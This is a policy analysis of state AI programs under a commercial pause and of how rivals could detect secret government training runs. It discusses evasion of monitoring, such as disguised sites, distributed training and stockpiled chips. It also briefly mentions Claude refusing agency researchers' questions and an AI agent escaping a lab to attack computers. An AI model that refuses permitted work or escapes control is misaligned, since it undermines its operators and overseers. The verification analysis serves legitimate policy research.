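Solstice is part of the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research across the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* also describes a smaller machine, Equinox, with 10,000 chips. Builders were installing Equinox in May 2026, according to gentic.news. UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* reports that the deal gives government researchers access to Oracle's computing while they wait.

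The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a public American state program with frontier-scale hardware. Its stated purpose is scientific discovery, and scientists in many fields will want time on the machines. A president could order the national laboratories to use that time to train a general-purpose model, but nobody has announced such an order.

The armed forces mostly use company models. Cameron Stanley, the defense department's top AI official, said on 23 September that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier AI. Before its launch, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used any AI. Stanley said the Pentagon wanted to harness the labs' "commercial dominance", MeriTalk reported.

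The companies have agreed to different terms for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems and keeps security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI won't supply models without safety training. The agreement doesn't cover the NSA, which would need a separate agreement.

Google accepted looser conditions in April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* says the Pentagon can use Google's Gemini models for any lawful purpose, and Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

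Until this year, the military's language models could process classified documents but not be trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying a March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* report, describes a plan to allow such training. A copy of a company's model would be trained in a secure data centre on material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would rarely see it. Officials wanted to test the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

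A model trained this way would be a state program's product, even though a company had done the earlier and more expensive part. The plan came from an unnamed defence official, and it isn't evidence that the Pentagon has since trained anything.

### Anthropic and the NSA

The Hindustan Times, summarising reporting by *The New York Times*, says Anthropic started with 25 pages of restrictions and cut them to two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which Hegseth refused. On 3 March he declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

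The Pentagon then struggled to enforce its decision. In mid-July the Air Force told several large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, officials told the contractors they didn't have to do it yet.

Meanwhile the NSA, part of the Defense Department, kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software weaknesses. It had permission to do so as an experiment. According to the Hindustan Times, it used the model to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A senior official who had recently left the government compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament".

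Courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal court in California threw one out as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic was still challenging that ruling in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority thought the way Anthropic trains its models could interfere with military operations, even if the company had no access to a model after delivering it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.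 Officials feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to help during an operation.

The NSA has a great deal of money and long experience with large computers, yet its officials argued that without Mythos they would find it much harder to find and fix weaknesses in military systems. They had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to keep the tool, but the simplest explanation is that the agency had nothing as good of its own. It might still have been able to build something comparable if it had started several years earlier.

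The Pentagon could risk a dispute with Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers. OpenAI reached its classified agreement days before the formal designation, and Google followed in April. But if a limit stopped all the companies from training stronger models, the Pentagon couldn't get one by switching suppliers.

The dispute also gave the Pentagon a new reason to do its own training. Any company that trains a model influences what the model will refuse to do, and the government can't remove that influence just by keeping the company's engineers away from the finished product. If officials want a model that reliably follows military orders, they may decide to retrain one themselves, which a limit on commercial labs alone would allow.

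### What the Chinese state is doing

The best public evidence about the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from its procurement notices. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. But of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership.

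These contracts cover many kinds of AI, so they can't show who trains China's strongest language models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, China's leading commercial labs, not the government, build its most capable models. They have read thousands of PLA documents for CSET, including requests for systems that use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

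The PLA wants these models for a wide range of work. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber operations training ground that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". Another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. Another request was for a DeepSeek system that could command a group of unmanned vehicles.

DeepSeek seems to be the PLA's favourite supplier. Reuters found a dozen army tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek's models and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens over six months, which they note is still a small number on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts, and one of the largest winners builds its systems mainly on Huawei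 chips.

China's military universities are studying the same commercial models. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology have written about using DeepSeek in electronic warfare and claim that it needs much less energy to train than comparable Western models. Specialists at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy were less enthusiastic, writing that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones and that the more compact V3 sometimes suggested overaggressive targets. As Cheung and Lau describe it, none of this work involves training a rival to DeepSeek from scratch.

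The PLA's hardware requests are also modest. McFaul and Bresnick found a military laboratory that wanted sixteen H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Sixteen chips would take about 2,500 years to complete the run in the example. In 2024 another unit asked to rent time on an outside supplier's supercomputer, which suggests it didn't have enough computing power of its own.

The Chinese state does own large computers. Pilz and colleagues rank Sunway OceanLight, the slowest machine in the table above, as the world's leading AI supercomputer in 2021, although they weren't sure whether its processors should count as AI chips. Chinese owners stopped reporting their machines to the main international ranking of supercomputers in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. The state may therefore have newer and faster machines that foreigners don't know about.

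Procurement notices show that many ordinary units depend on commercial models, but they can't show that no classified laboratory is training its own, because an army wouldn't advertise its most secret project on a public website. China's shortage of chips makes such a project less likely but doesn't rule it out. If China has the estimated one million H100-equivalents, a training run using 145,000 of them would take up about a seventh of the country's known supply. The same run would need about 1% of what the five American companies own.

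China has reportedly been working in secret to end that shortage. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen where engineers have built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines use light to etch the circuits of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Former ASML engineers worked on the prototype under false names and had identity cards in those names.

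They completed the machine in early 2025. It could generate the right kind of light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the Chinese authorities didn't respond to its questions.

If the report is accurate, Beijing can organise a large secret project in advanced technology and recruit foreign-trained experts for it. It doesn't follow that Beijing has a secret project to train AI. Even in Shenzhen, the state relied on Huawei to coordinate a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers. A Chinese state program for frontier AI would probably need DeepSeek or Alibaba in a similar role.

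### Training somebody else's model

A government can avoid most of the cost of building a model from scratch by doing more post-training on an existing one, using examples such as intelligence reports or records of successful cyberattacks. Its engineers can also let the model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that work. The model keeps most of its general knowledge while it gets better at the chosen work.

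If this took 1% as many operations as the original run in the example, the government would need about 1,450 chips for 100 days:

5 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1,450

They would use about 2 megawatts. Equinox, the smaller of the two Energy Department machines, could do the job in about two weeks. The 1% is only an illustration. Some specialised training takes far less, and an ambitious effort to improve a model's reasoning could take much more.

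The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that China's armed forces and defence industry had already adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work.

Engineers who can't get a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and other Chinese labs reportedly distilled American models. A pause on training wouldn't stop distillation as long as the companies kept selling access to their existing models.

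Further training works best when the original model is already strong. It could make a good general model excellent at hacking, but it might not produce the wider abilities of a much larger training run. A state that relied on further training could still pass the frontier in one field, such as cyber operations, while commercial labs made no progress.

### What a government could requisition

If the US government couldn't buy what it needed to build frontier AI, it could try to take it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) studies a scenario in which the government takes control of the most advanced AI development. She points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence. It also gives the president some control over the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities.

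Read literally, the act might let the government claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The companies would probably sue, as Anthropic did over a much smaller matter.

Cloud companies could provide chips and electricity fairly quickly, because they already supply computing to outside customers. A lab could also hand over its model weights, though the government might need help from the lab's staff to use them well. The staff would be harder to requisition. The government can force a contract on a company, but the engineers can resign, and they might not want to join a program that had just seized their employer's work.

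The Chinese government has more direct power over its companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a company that refused a request from the party's leaders would have little hope of winning in court. But the government can't requisition advanced chips that China doesn't have. It also has less to seize, since the army can already use most of the companies' published models for free.

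### What a commercial pause would do to state programs

McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's commercial labs would ultimately slow the PLA, because the PLA uses the labs' models. Slowing American labs should slow the Pentagon for the same reason. If companies in both countries stopped training stronger models, both militaries would lose their usual source of better ones.

But McFaul and Bresnick are defending restrictions on China's access to chips, which reduce the computing power available to everyone in the country. A pause on commercial training would not remove any chips, and a government could rent the ones that companies no longer needed.

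A pause on commercial labs might leave fewer idle chips for a government than expected, because companies would still be selling their existing models and could use the spare chips to serve more customers. Epoch AI also notes that the top labs don't use much of the world's AI compute, so a government willing to pay could probably find chips without a pause. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, so a later pause would free more.

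Staff might matter more than chips. A pause would leave many researchers without their usual work, and governments could offer them money and a chance to continue. The Shenzhen project suggests this can be effective, since its recruits had spent years at the one company that knew how to build the machine. China's wider recruitment drive for chip experts offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Many of the employees who signed the letter on pacing the frontier would presumably refuse to help a government speed up, but a state program wouldn't need most of the industry's researchers.

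The companies also pay for most of the chips. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for bigger machines. If a long pause made investors lose interest, chipmakers would sell fewer chips, and a state program would have to pay more of the cost itself.

A pause of a few months would probably hold state programs back. Agencies would immediately stop receiving better models, while hiring researchers, getting them security clearances and preparing a large data centre would take much longer. A pause of several years would give governments time to do this and a stronger reason to do it, since an agency that wanted a better model could no longer wait for a company to make one.

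American companies own far more chips than Chinese companies, so the US government could build a much larger state program from the chips a pause left idle. The Chinese government could direct its companies more easily but would have less computing power to give them.

If only American companies paused, the PLA could keep downloading stronger Chinese models while the Pentagon was limited to the ones it already had. In September, Stanley rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", the same phrase the former official used. A one-sided pause would also give the Pentagon its strongest reason yet to train its own model.

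## Could a rival detect a secret government AI project?

A rival would probably find a large new data centre, because it uses as much electricity as a town and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The rival could easily miss a small one. Photographs of the outside can't show whether the computers inside are training an AI model, running an old one or forecasting the weather.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of finding data centres that a government has hidden from the task of checking declared ones for unreported work. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever method is easier to get away with, so inspections are about as effective as the weaker of these two checks.

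A government that plans to break a limit it has accepted has to worry that a rival will find its computers or learn what they are being used for. If the limit exempts its program, it can leave the buildings in plain view. The rival then has to work out what the computers are doing, which is much harder than finding them.

### Looking for buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a data centre can get before each detection method stops working. Their best clue from satellites is the cooling equipment. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips produces about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few American commercial buildings that small have even one cooling tower, so a row of towers would look odd.

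The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like the equipment on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one piece of open research, a program that detects data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are very few, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But the threshold applies only if nobody has tried to disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think observers could rule out a disguised site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they expect hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

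The training run in the earlier example needed about 200 megawatts, twenty times the threshold. A government that used that much power at one site should expect foreign analysts to notice it. They might not recognise it as an AI project, though. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and many of them have nothing to do with AI. Some American cryptocurrency mines use up to 500 megawatts. Infrared images can show that a building gives off a lot of heat, but not whether AI is the cause.

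Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but a government can close its airspace to them. Electricity records could also help, since a data centre uses power steadily day and night while most offices don't. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also use power steadily, and a rival would need to get hold of the records.

Six of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include satellite surveillance. Baker and colleagues, whose paper is one of the six, count it only as a supplement to stronger methods because a determined government could evade it. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Koopmanschap and Barten get their most encouraging results for sites that nobody is trying to hide, while Baker and colleagues are planning for a state that conceals its sites.

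### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their report gives two reasons: many data centres don't train AI, and the chip supply chain is easier to secure because it has so few suppliers. Besides ASML's etching machines, the chain depends on Taiwan's TSMC, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and on three companies that make fast memory for AI chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre.

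Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would be enough to control new chips. If it failed, governments could stop production by closing a handful of factories. This assumes that the governments concerned cooperate. Foreigners couldn't count the chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei unless Beijing let them in.

Sales records are less useful for chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Apart from chips it attributes to China as a whole, the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

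Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, about seven times the 145,000 in the earlier example. Most presumably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has had a reason to look up, so the gap isn't evidence of a secret project, but it does mean that public records can't rule one out.

A rival could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's public catalogue covers only large, visible data centres and gives locations for about 15% of the world's leading AI chips.

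### Compared with a germ weapons laboratory

A frontier training run is much easier to detect than a germ weapons laboratory because it needs enough power for a town and a large supply of advanced chips. A government that wants 145,000 AI chips has to buy them or build a very advanced industry to make them. A germ weapons laboratory can grow its germs from a tiny sample without ordering more, and Biopreparat's equipment could pass for a vaccine maker's.

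Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks that secret AI research, as distinct from training runs, would be harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few of them. He cites a study of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

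A finished model is also easy to hide, since its weights fit on a few hard drives. A stock of freeze-dried germs is similarly easy to hide.

Accidents can draw attention to either kind of project, as the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk did. An AI agent that escaped from a military laboratory and attacked foreign computers might do the same, but investigators would first have to work out where it came from. They would not have a line of victims on a map to help them trace the source, as investigators did in Sverdlovsk.

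### Spies, informers and interviews

Unlike a photograph, messages and people can reveal a project's purpose. Scher's catalogue lists 28 ways of checking a ban on certain AI research, eight of which are meant for secret projects. He ranks them informally by weighing their likely benefits against their drawbacks. The table follows his order.

| Method | What it would involve | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
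| Whistleblowers | Safe ways to report, rewards, and asylum for informers and their families | The US financial regulator has paid informers more than $2 billion since 2010 |
| Intelligence on known targets | Intercepting messages, and watching for chip rentals and hiring | Ordinary intelligence work |
| Intelligence to find unknown targets | Human sources, intercepts and scientific papers | Searches for secret nuclear, chemical and germ weapons |
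| Interviews | Questioning researchers and officials | Inspectors may do this under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| International search warrants | Searching buildings, files and computers | The same convention allows inspections at short notice, but no country has ever demanded one |
| Orders from leaders | Telling officials to refuse and report forbidden work | The CIA's director told staff in 1973 to report improper activities |
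| Lie detectors | Testing researchers and officials | The CIA and NSA use them, though scientists haven't shown that they are reliable |
| Sting operations | Posing as a secret project to catch willing recruits or chip sellers | Drug and terrorism cases |

Scher says orders from leaders aren't really a way to check anything, though they might make a secret project less likely. The CIA's record supports him, since the agency was still keeping its forbidden shellfish toxin when the director gave that order.

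The whole catalogue assumes an agreement that makes some AI research illegal in the countries that sign it. Without one, a judge would have no grounds for a warrant, and inspectors would have no right to interview anyone. If a limit covered only companies, a rival investigating a military program would have to rely mostly on its spies and any informers it could attract.

Intercepted messages might be the quickest way to learn what a project is for, if its staff are careless. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how well interception works, because a careful project can suppress the signals that interception depends on. Baker and colleagues point out that other countries find it hard to check what a spy agency tells them. The agency may also refuse to publish its evidence for fear of exposing the source, as the British and Americans did with Pasechnik's account of Biopreparat.

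The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers credited for several models: 287 at OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for the first Gemini models. Those lists probably omit the people who built and maintained the data centres. If each of several hundred people independently had a 1% chance of talking, at least one almost certainly would.

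People who work on secret projects aren't independent of their employer, which vets them, watches them and tells each one as little as possible, as the Soviet authorities did at Biopreparat's institutes. An electrician at a military data centre could reveal that it existed and perhaps how many chips it held, but might believe the chips were for weather forecasting.

AI may also reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect that some would remain, such as managers and facilities staff. Scher writes that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project might need computing power but hardly any researchers. He thinks whistleblowers and spies are the most likely to expose a secret project, and both methods require someone who knows about it to talk.

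### The physicists who stopped publishing

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a nuclear physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign scientific journals no longer contained articles on nuclear subjects. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were building nuclear weapons and that their governments had made the work secret. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research and build a bomb.

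Flyorov was right, but the silence began before there was a large bomb project to hide. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's history of the project, says that a group of physicists tried to stop publication by voluntary agreement in the spring of 1939. Leading American and British scientists accepted, but Frédéric Joliot, the foremost French nuclear physicist, refused, and most papers were still published for about another year. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published, mainly because of the work on uranium.

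The first papers went missing in 1940 because physicists were worried about an atomic bomb, so a reader who inferred that the Americans were already building one would have been too early. By 1942 the lack of papers concealed the Manhattan Project, but a reader could not have detected the change from the journals.

Soviet spies had confirmed Flyorov's guess that the West had a nuclear project by the time the government recalled him from the front in 1943. In 1944, Boris Merkulov reported to the head of the interior ministry on continuing efforts to learn about uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*). The missing papers had given Flyorov a reason to raise the alarm, and spies could then check whether he was right.

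Missing publications are a useful clue only if the researchers would normally have published. Many AI companies already keep their best methods secret, so a lack of papers from them means little. It would be more suspicious if a Chinese military university that had been writing about DeepSeek suddenly stopped, or if twenty specialists in large training runs left their jobs in the same month and none of them turned up anywhere else.

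Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI, so an intelligence agency could try to follow their careers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two suggest this, and Scher is the lead author of both. Tracking careers would work worst just after a commercial pause began, when thousands of researchers might change jobs for ordinary reasons.

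### What is the data centre doing?

Suppose the Pentagon builds and announces a data centre for AI, and China wants to know whether it is training a frontier model there. Satellite images and power lines would give a rough idea of the site's capacity. If the site uses 200 megawatts, it could at most complete the training run in the earlier example in 100 days. But most chips that can run a model can also train one, so the same chips might spend all 100 days answering questions from army clerks instead.

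The pattern of power use might reveal whether chips are training a model or answering questions, since the two tasks put different demands on them. Scher and Thiergart think the pattern would probably be hard to interpret if the owner were trying to mislead the observer. Baker and colleagues consider such measurements useful but too coarse to be conclusive.

A RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews sets out six better ways of checking. It covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and it assumes that a state might be determined to cheat.

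1. **Security features inside the chips** could keep a record of what each chip has run.
2. **Devices on the network cables** could copy samples of the data passing between chips, to compare with what the owner says they are doing.
3. **Sensors** could measure the chips' power use, while separate computers that both sides trust repeat parts of the declared work to see whether the results match.
4. **Whistleblower programs** could give staff a safe way to report violations.
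5. **Interviews** could catch staff in contradictions.
6. **National intelligence agencies** could look for evidence without the owner's help.

Each of these methods is supposed to work even if the others fail, but the technical ones aren't ready. Existing chips probably have security flaws that their owners could exploit, and nobody has yet solved all the problems of checking a chip's work from outside. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chooses its staff carefully.

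The sensors also leave a margin of error. An inspector would add up the time all the chips were running, subtract the time the declared work needed, and see whether enough was left for a violation. If the site had 145,000 chips and the inspector could account for 99% of their time, the missing 1% would equal 1,450 chips running continuously. That is too few to train a new frontier model, but as many as were needed in the earlier example to retrain an existing model for military work. Baker and colleagues accept that such checks suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter much.

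Scher and Thiergart prefer a simpler restriction. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly exchange short pieces of text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. The site could still answer questions but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would have to enter the building, but they wouldn't need to read the owner's code, which might make the restriction easier for an army to accept.

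All the technical checks need the owner's permission, and a government running an exempt program has no reason to give it. China would have to rely on spies, or wait for the Pentagon to do something that required a better model than any company sold. The wait could be long, because a project that used its model only to do more AI research might show no outward results until it was far ahead.

### Why detection would get harder

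Better algorithms let developers train a model of the same ability with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to about a third each year. If that continued, and a secret project used the same kind of chips throughout, the run from the earlier example would shrink like this:

| Years later | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
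| 1 | 48,000 | 67 megawatts |
| 2 | 16,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 3 | 5,400 | 7 megawatts |

By the third year the site would be below the size that the satellite study could detect. If the project could also get newer chips, whose performance per watt has been improving about 1.6 times a year, it would reach that point in about two years:

200 ÷ (3 × 1.6)² ≈ 9 megawatts

The project would then have a model about as good as the best of 2025. This would be of little concern if other developers had since built much better models, but under a pause they might not have.

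The table is an extrapolation, and progress could be slower. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important new methods give different benefits in large training runs than in small ones, so a secret project couldn't always test its ideas on a few chips. A ban on the research itself would slow progress further. Scher guesses that it might cut frontier AI research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. A limit on the size of companies' training runs wouldn't have that effect, because their researchers could keep improving algorithms in smaller experiments and a government could copy whatever they published.

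Distributed training, in which chips in different places work on one model, would make the buildings smaller without reducing the total computing power. Scher and Thiergart imagine a project with 100,000 chips in 20 data centres of 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Even if splitting the work added 30% to the cost, a government could afford it.

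The main technical obstacle is the amount of data the sites have to exchange. Clark (2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind that cut the necessary connection speed about a hundredfold while producing models of similar quality. The company Prime Intellect has used an earlier version to train a model with 10 billion weights. Frontier models are much bigger, and it isn't clear how well the method would work for them.

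A government that spread its chips across twenty sites to avoid satellites would also need twenty sets of guards, technicians and electricity contracts, so more people could report the project. Baker and colleagues expect that informers and chip records would still work for detecting a project divided this way, even if it were hard to find by inspection or satellite.

Chips bought before a limit are a more immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But negotiations take time, and a government that expected a limit could put chips aside while it was still legal to buy them. The inspectors' first count would then be wrong, and their records of new chips wouldn't correct it. The hidden chips would eventually break down, but until then better algorithms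 would let them do more each year.

### What an empty search is worth

If analysts look for a secret project and find nothing, how reassured they should be depends on how likely they thought the project was before they looked and how likely they were to find it if it existed. Nobody has measured either probability, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a rival has a secret project, and that their monitoring would catch such a project 70% of the time. In 100 situations like this, 30 would involve a real project. The monitoring would catch 21 of them and miss 9. In the other 70 there would be nothing to find. So the analysts would find nothing 79 times, and in 9 of those a project would exist:

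(0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.09 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 11%

That is a useful reduction from 30%. If the monitoring caught only 20% of projects, it would miss 24 of the 30, and finding nothing would hardly change the analysts' minds:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.24 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 26%

For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) says that international nuclear safeguards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. With a 90% chance of detection, a search that found nothing would lower the 30% to 4%. But nuclear inspectors mostly work with material that governments have declared, and they have a right to visit the sites. A rival looking for a military AI project would have neither advantage.

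Monitoring can also raise false alarms, as when analysts mistake a cryptocurrency mine for an AI data centre. Suppose this happens in 10% of the cases where there is no project. The 70% system would then give 21 correct alarms and 7 false ones:

(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.21 ÷ 0.28 = 75%

An alarm would make a secret project likely, but one alarm in four would be wrong. False alarms would also raise the chance that a project exists despite an empty search from 11% to 12.5%. With the 20% system, there would be 6 correct alarms and 7 false ones, so even after an alarm, a secret project would be slightly less likely than not.

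Using several methods helps, but they are likely to miss the same projects, and each one adds false alarms. Six independent methods that each caught 20% of projects would together catch about 74%. Real methods wouldn't be independent, since a government that is good at keeping secrets from its own staff is probably good at keeping them from foreign spies. And if each method had its own 10% false-alarm rate, at least one of the six would give a false alarm 47% of the time when there was nothing to find. Analysts would do better to wait until two different methods pointed to the same place.

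Much of the available evidence is even weaker for an exempt program. Suppose 90% of governments with a secret frontier project would have a large military data centre, and so would 60% of governments without one. Discovering the data centre would raise the analysts' estimate of the chance of a secret project from 30% to only 39%.

Two governments can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Even if false alarms never happened, a government that started out 60% sure of a secret project, used the 70% system and found nothing would still put the chance at 31%, about the same as the first government's estimate before it looked.

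## How would Washington and Beijing each judge the risk?

American officials who oppose a pause in AI development usually say that China would cheat, while Chinese officials usually say that the Americans want to hold China back. Better inspections might reassure Americans worried about hidden data centres, but they would not reassure Chinese officials who think the rules themselves favour the United States.

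### The American case against signing

Michaela Dodge, a defence researcher, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that China wants limits on AI because it intends to break them. In their view, American companies would mostly obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, but the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers didn't have to. They add that China is behind in both models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

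Dodge and Hochberg cite two precedents, Germany after the First World War, which broke the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They acknowledge that other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond, so that case isn't really about secrecy. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if American officials found a forbidden Chinese training run and decided that a trade deal mattered more.

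Their point about American law is strongest for companies. A court can fine a company that exceeds a cap, but few outsiders know enough about a classified project to sue over it. The CIA kept its shellfish toxin for five years after Nixon's order. A limit on commercial labs alone would put the enforceable duties on American companies, which are the strongest part of the country's AI industry.

Dodge and Hochberg also think that nobody could verify limits on AI, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) This is a good objection to a ban on particular uses, but a much weaker one to a cap on training runs, which applies whatever the model is for.

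They would rather deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which Washington and its allies can do without Beijing's consent. Their essay cites estimates that this advantage will last five to ten years. If that is right, the United States might have to negotiate later anyway, from a weaker position.

Government officials often state the objection more briefly. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", and according to MeriTalk he also said that the American technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead. His phrase describes a pause that only Americans observe. It applies to a joint pause only if he assumes, as Dodge and Hochberg do, that China would just pretend to observe it.

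Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That claim weakens the case, because a country that far behind would struggle to overtake American companies during a pause of a few months, even if it cheated from the first day. Officials can consistently believe that China is far behind and that it would win if Americans stopped, but only if they have a long pause in mind.

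A Chinese military program could also be dangerous without reaching the frontier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its opponents. It might be able to do that with a model well behind the best American ones.

### Americans who disagree

James Lewis, who writes on technology policy for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks international agreements on AI are premature. He was writing about AI and germ weapons, but his conditions for an agreement apply more generally. Governments must first see the same danger and then agree that they need to deal with it. American and Soviet leaders met those conditions after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when they had nearly fought a nuclear war and still remembered World War II, but Lewis sees nothing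 comparable in the case of AI.

Lewis disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg, who say China strongly prefers AI arms control. He thinks China has been unwilling to discuss the risks seriously and believes it can manage them without pausing. But he suspects it might negotiate if it saw a chance to slow the Americans down. In talks on conventional weapons, he says, Chinese negotiators always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not their own. A cap on training runs would be easy to manipulate in this way. If negotiators set it just above the largest run that Chinese developers could afford, only American companies would have to change their plans.

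The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, thinks the two governments can cooperate without trusting each other, as long as both understand what losing control of advanced AI could mean. It reasons that the Chinese Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and that an AI system causing chaos across the country could threaten that. It suspects Chinese leaders think they control their own labs and worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model to please investors.

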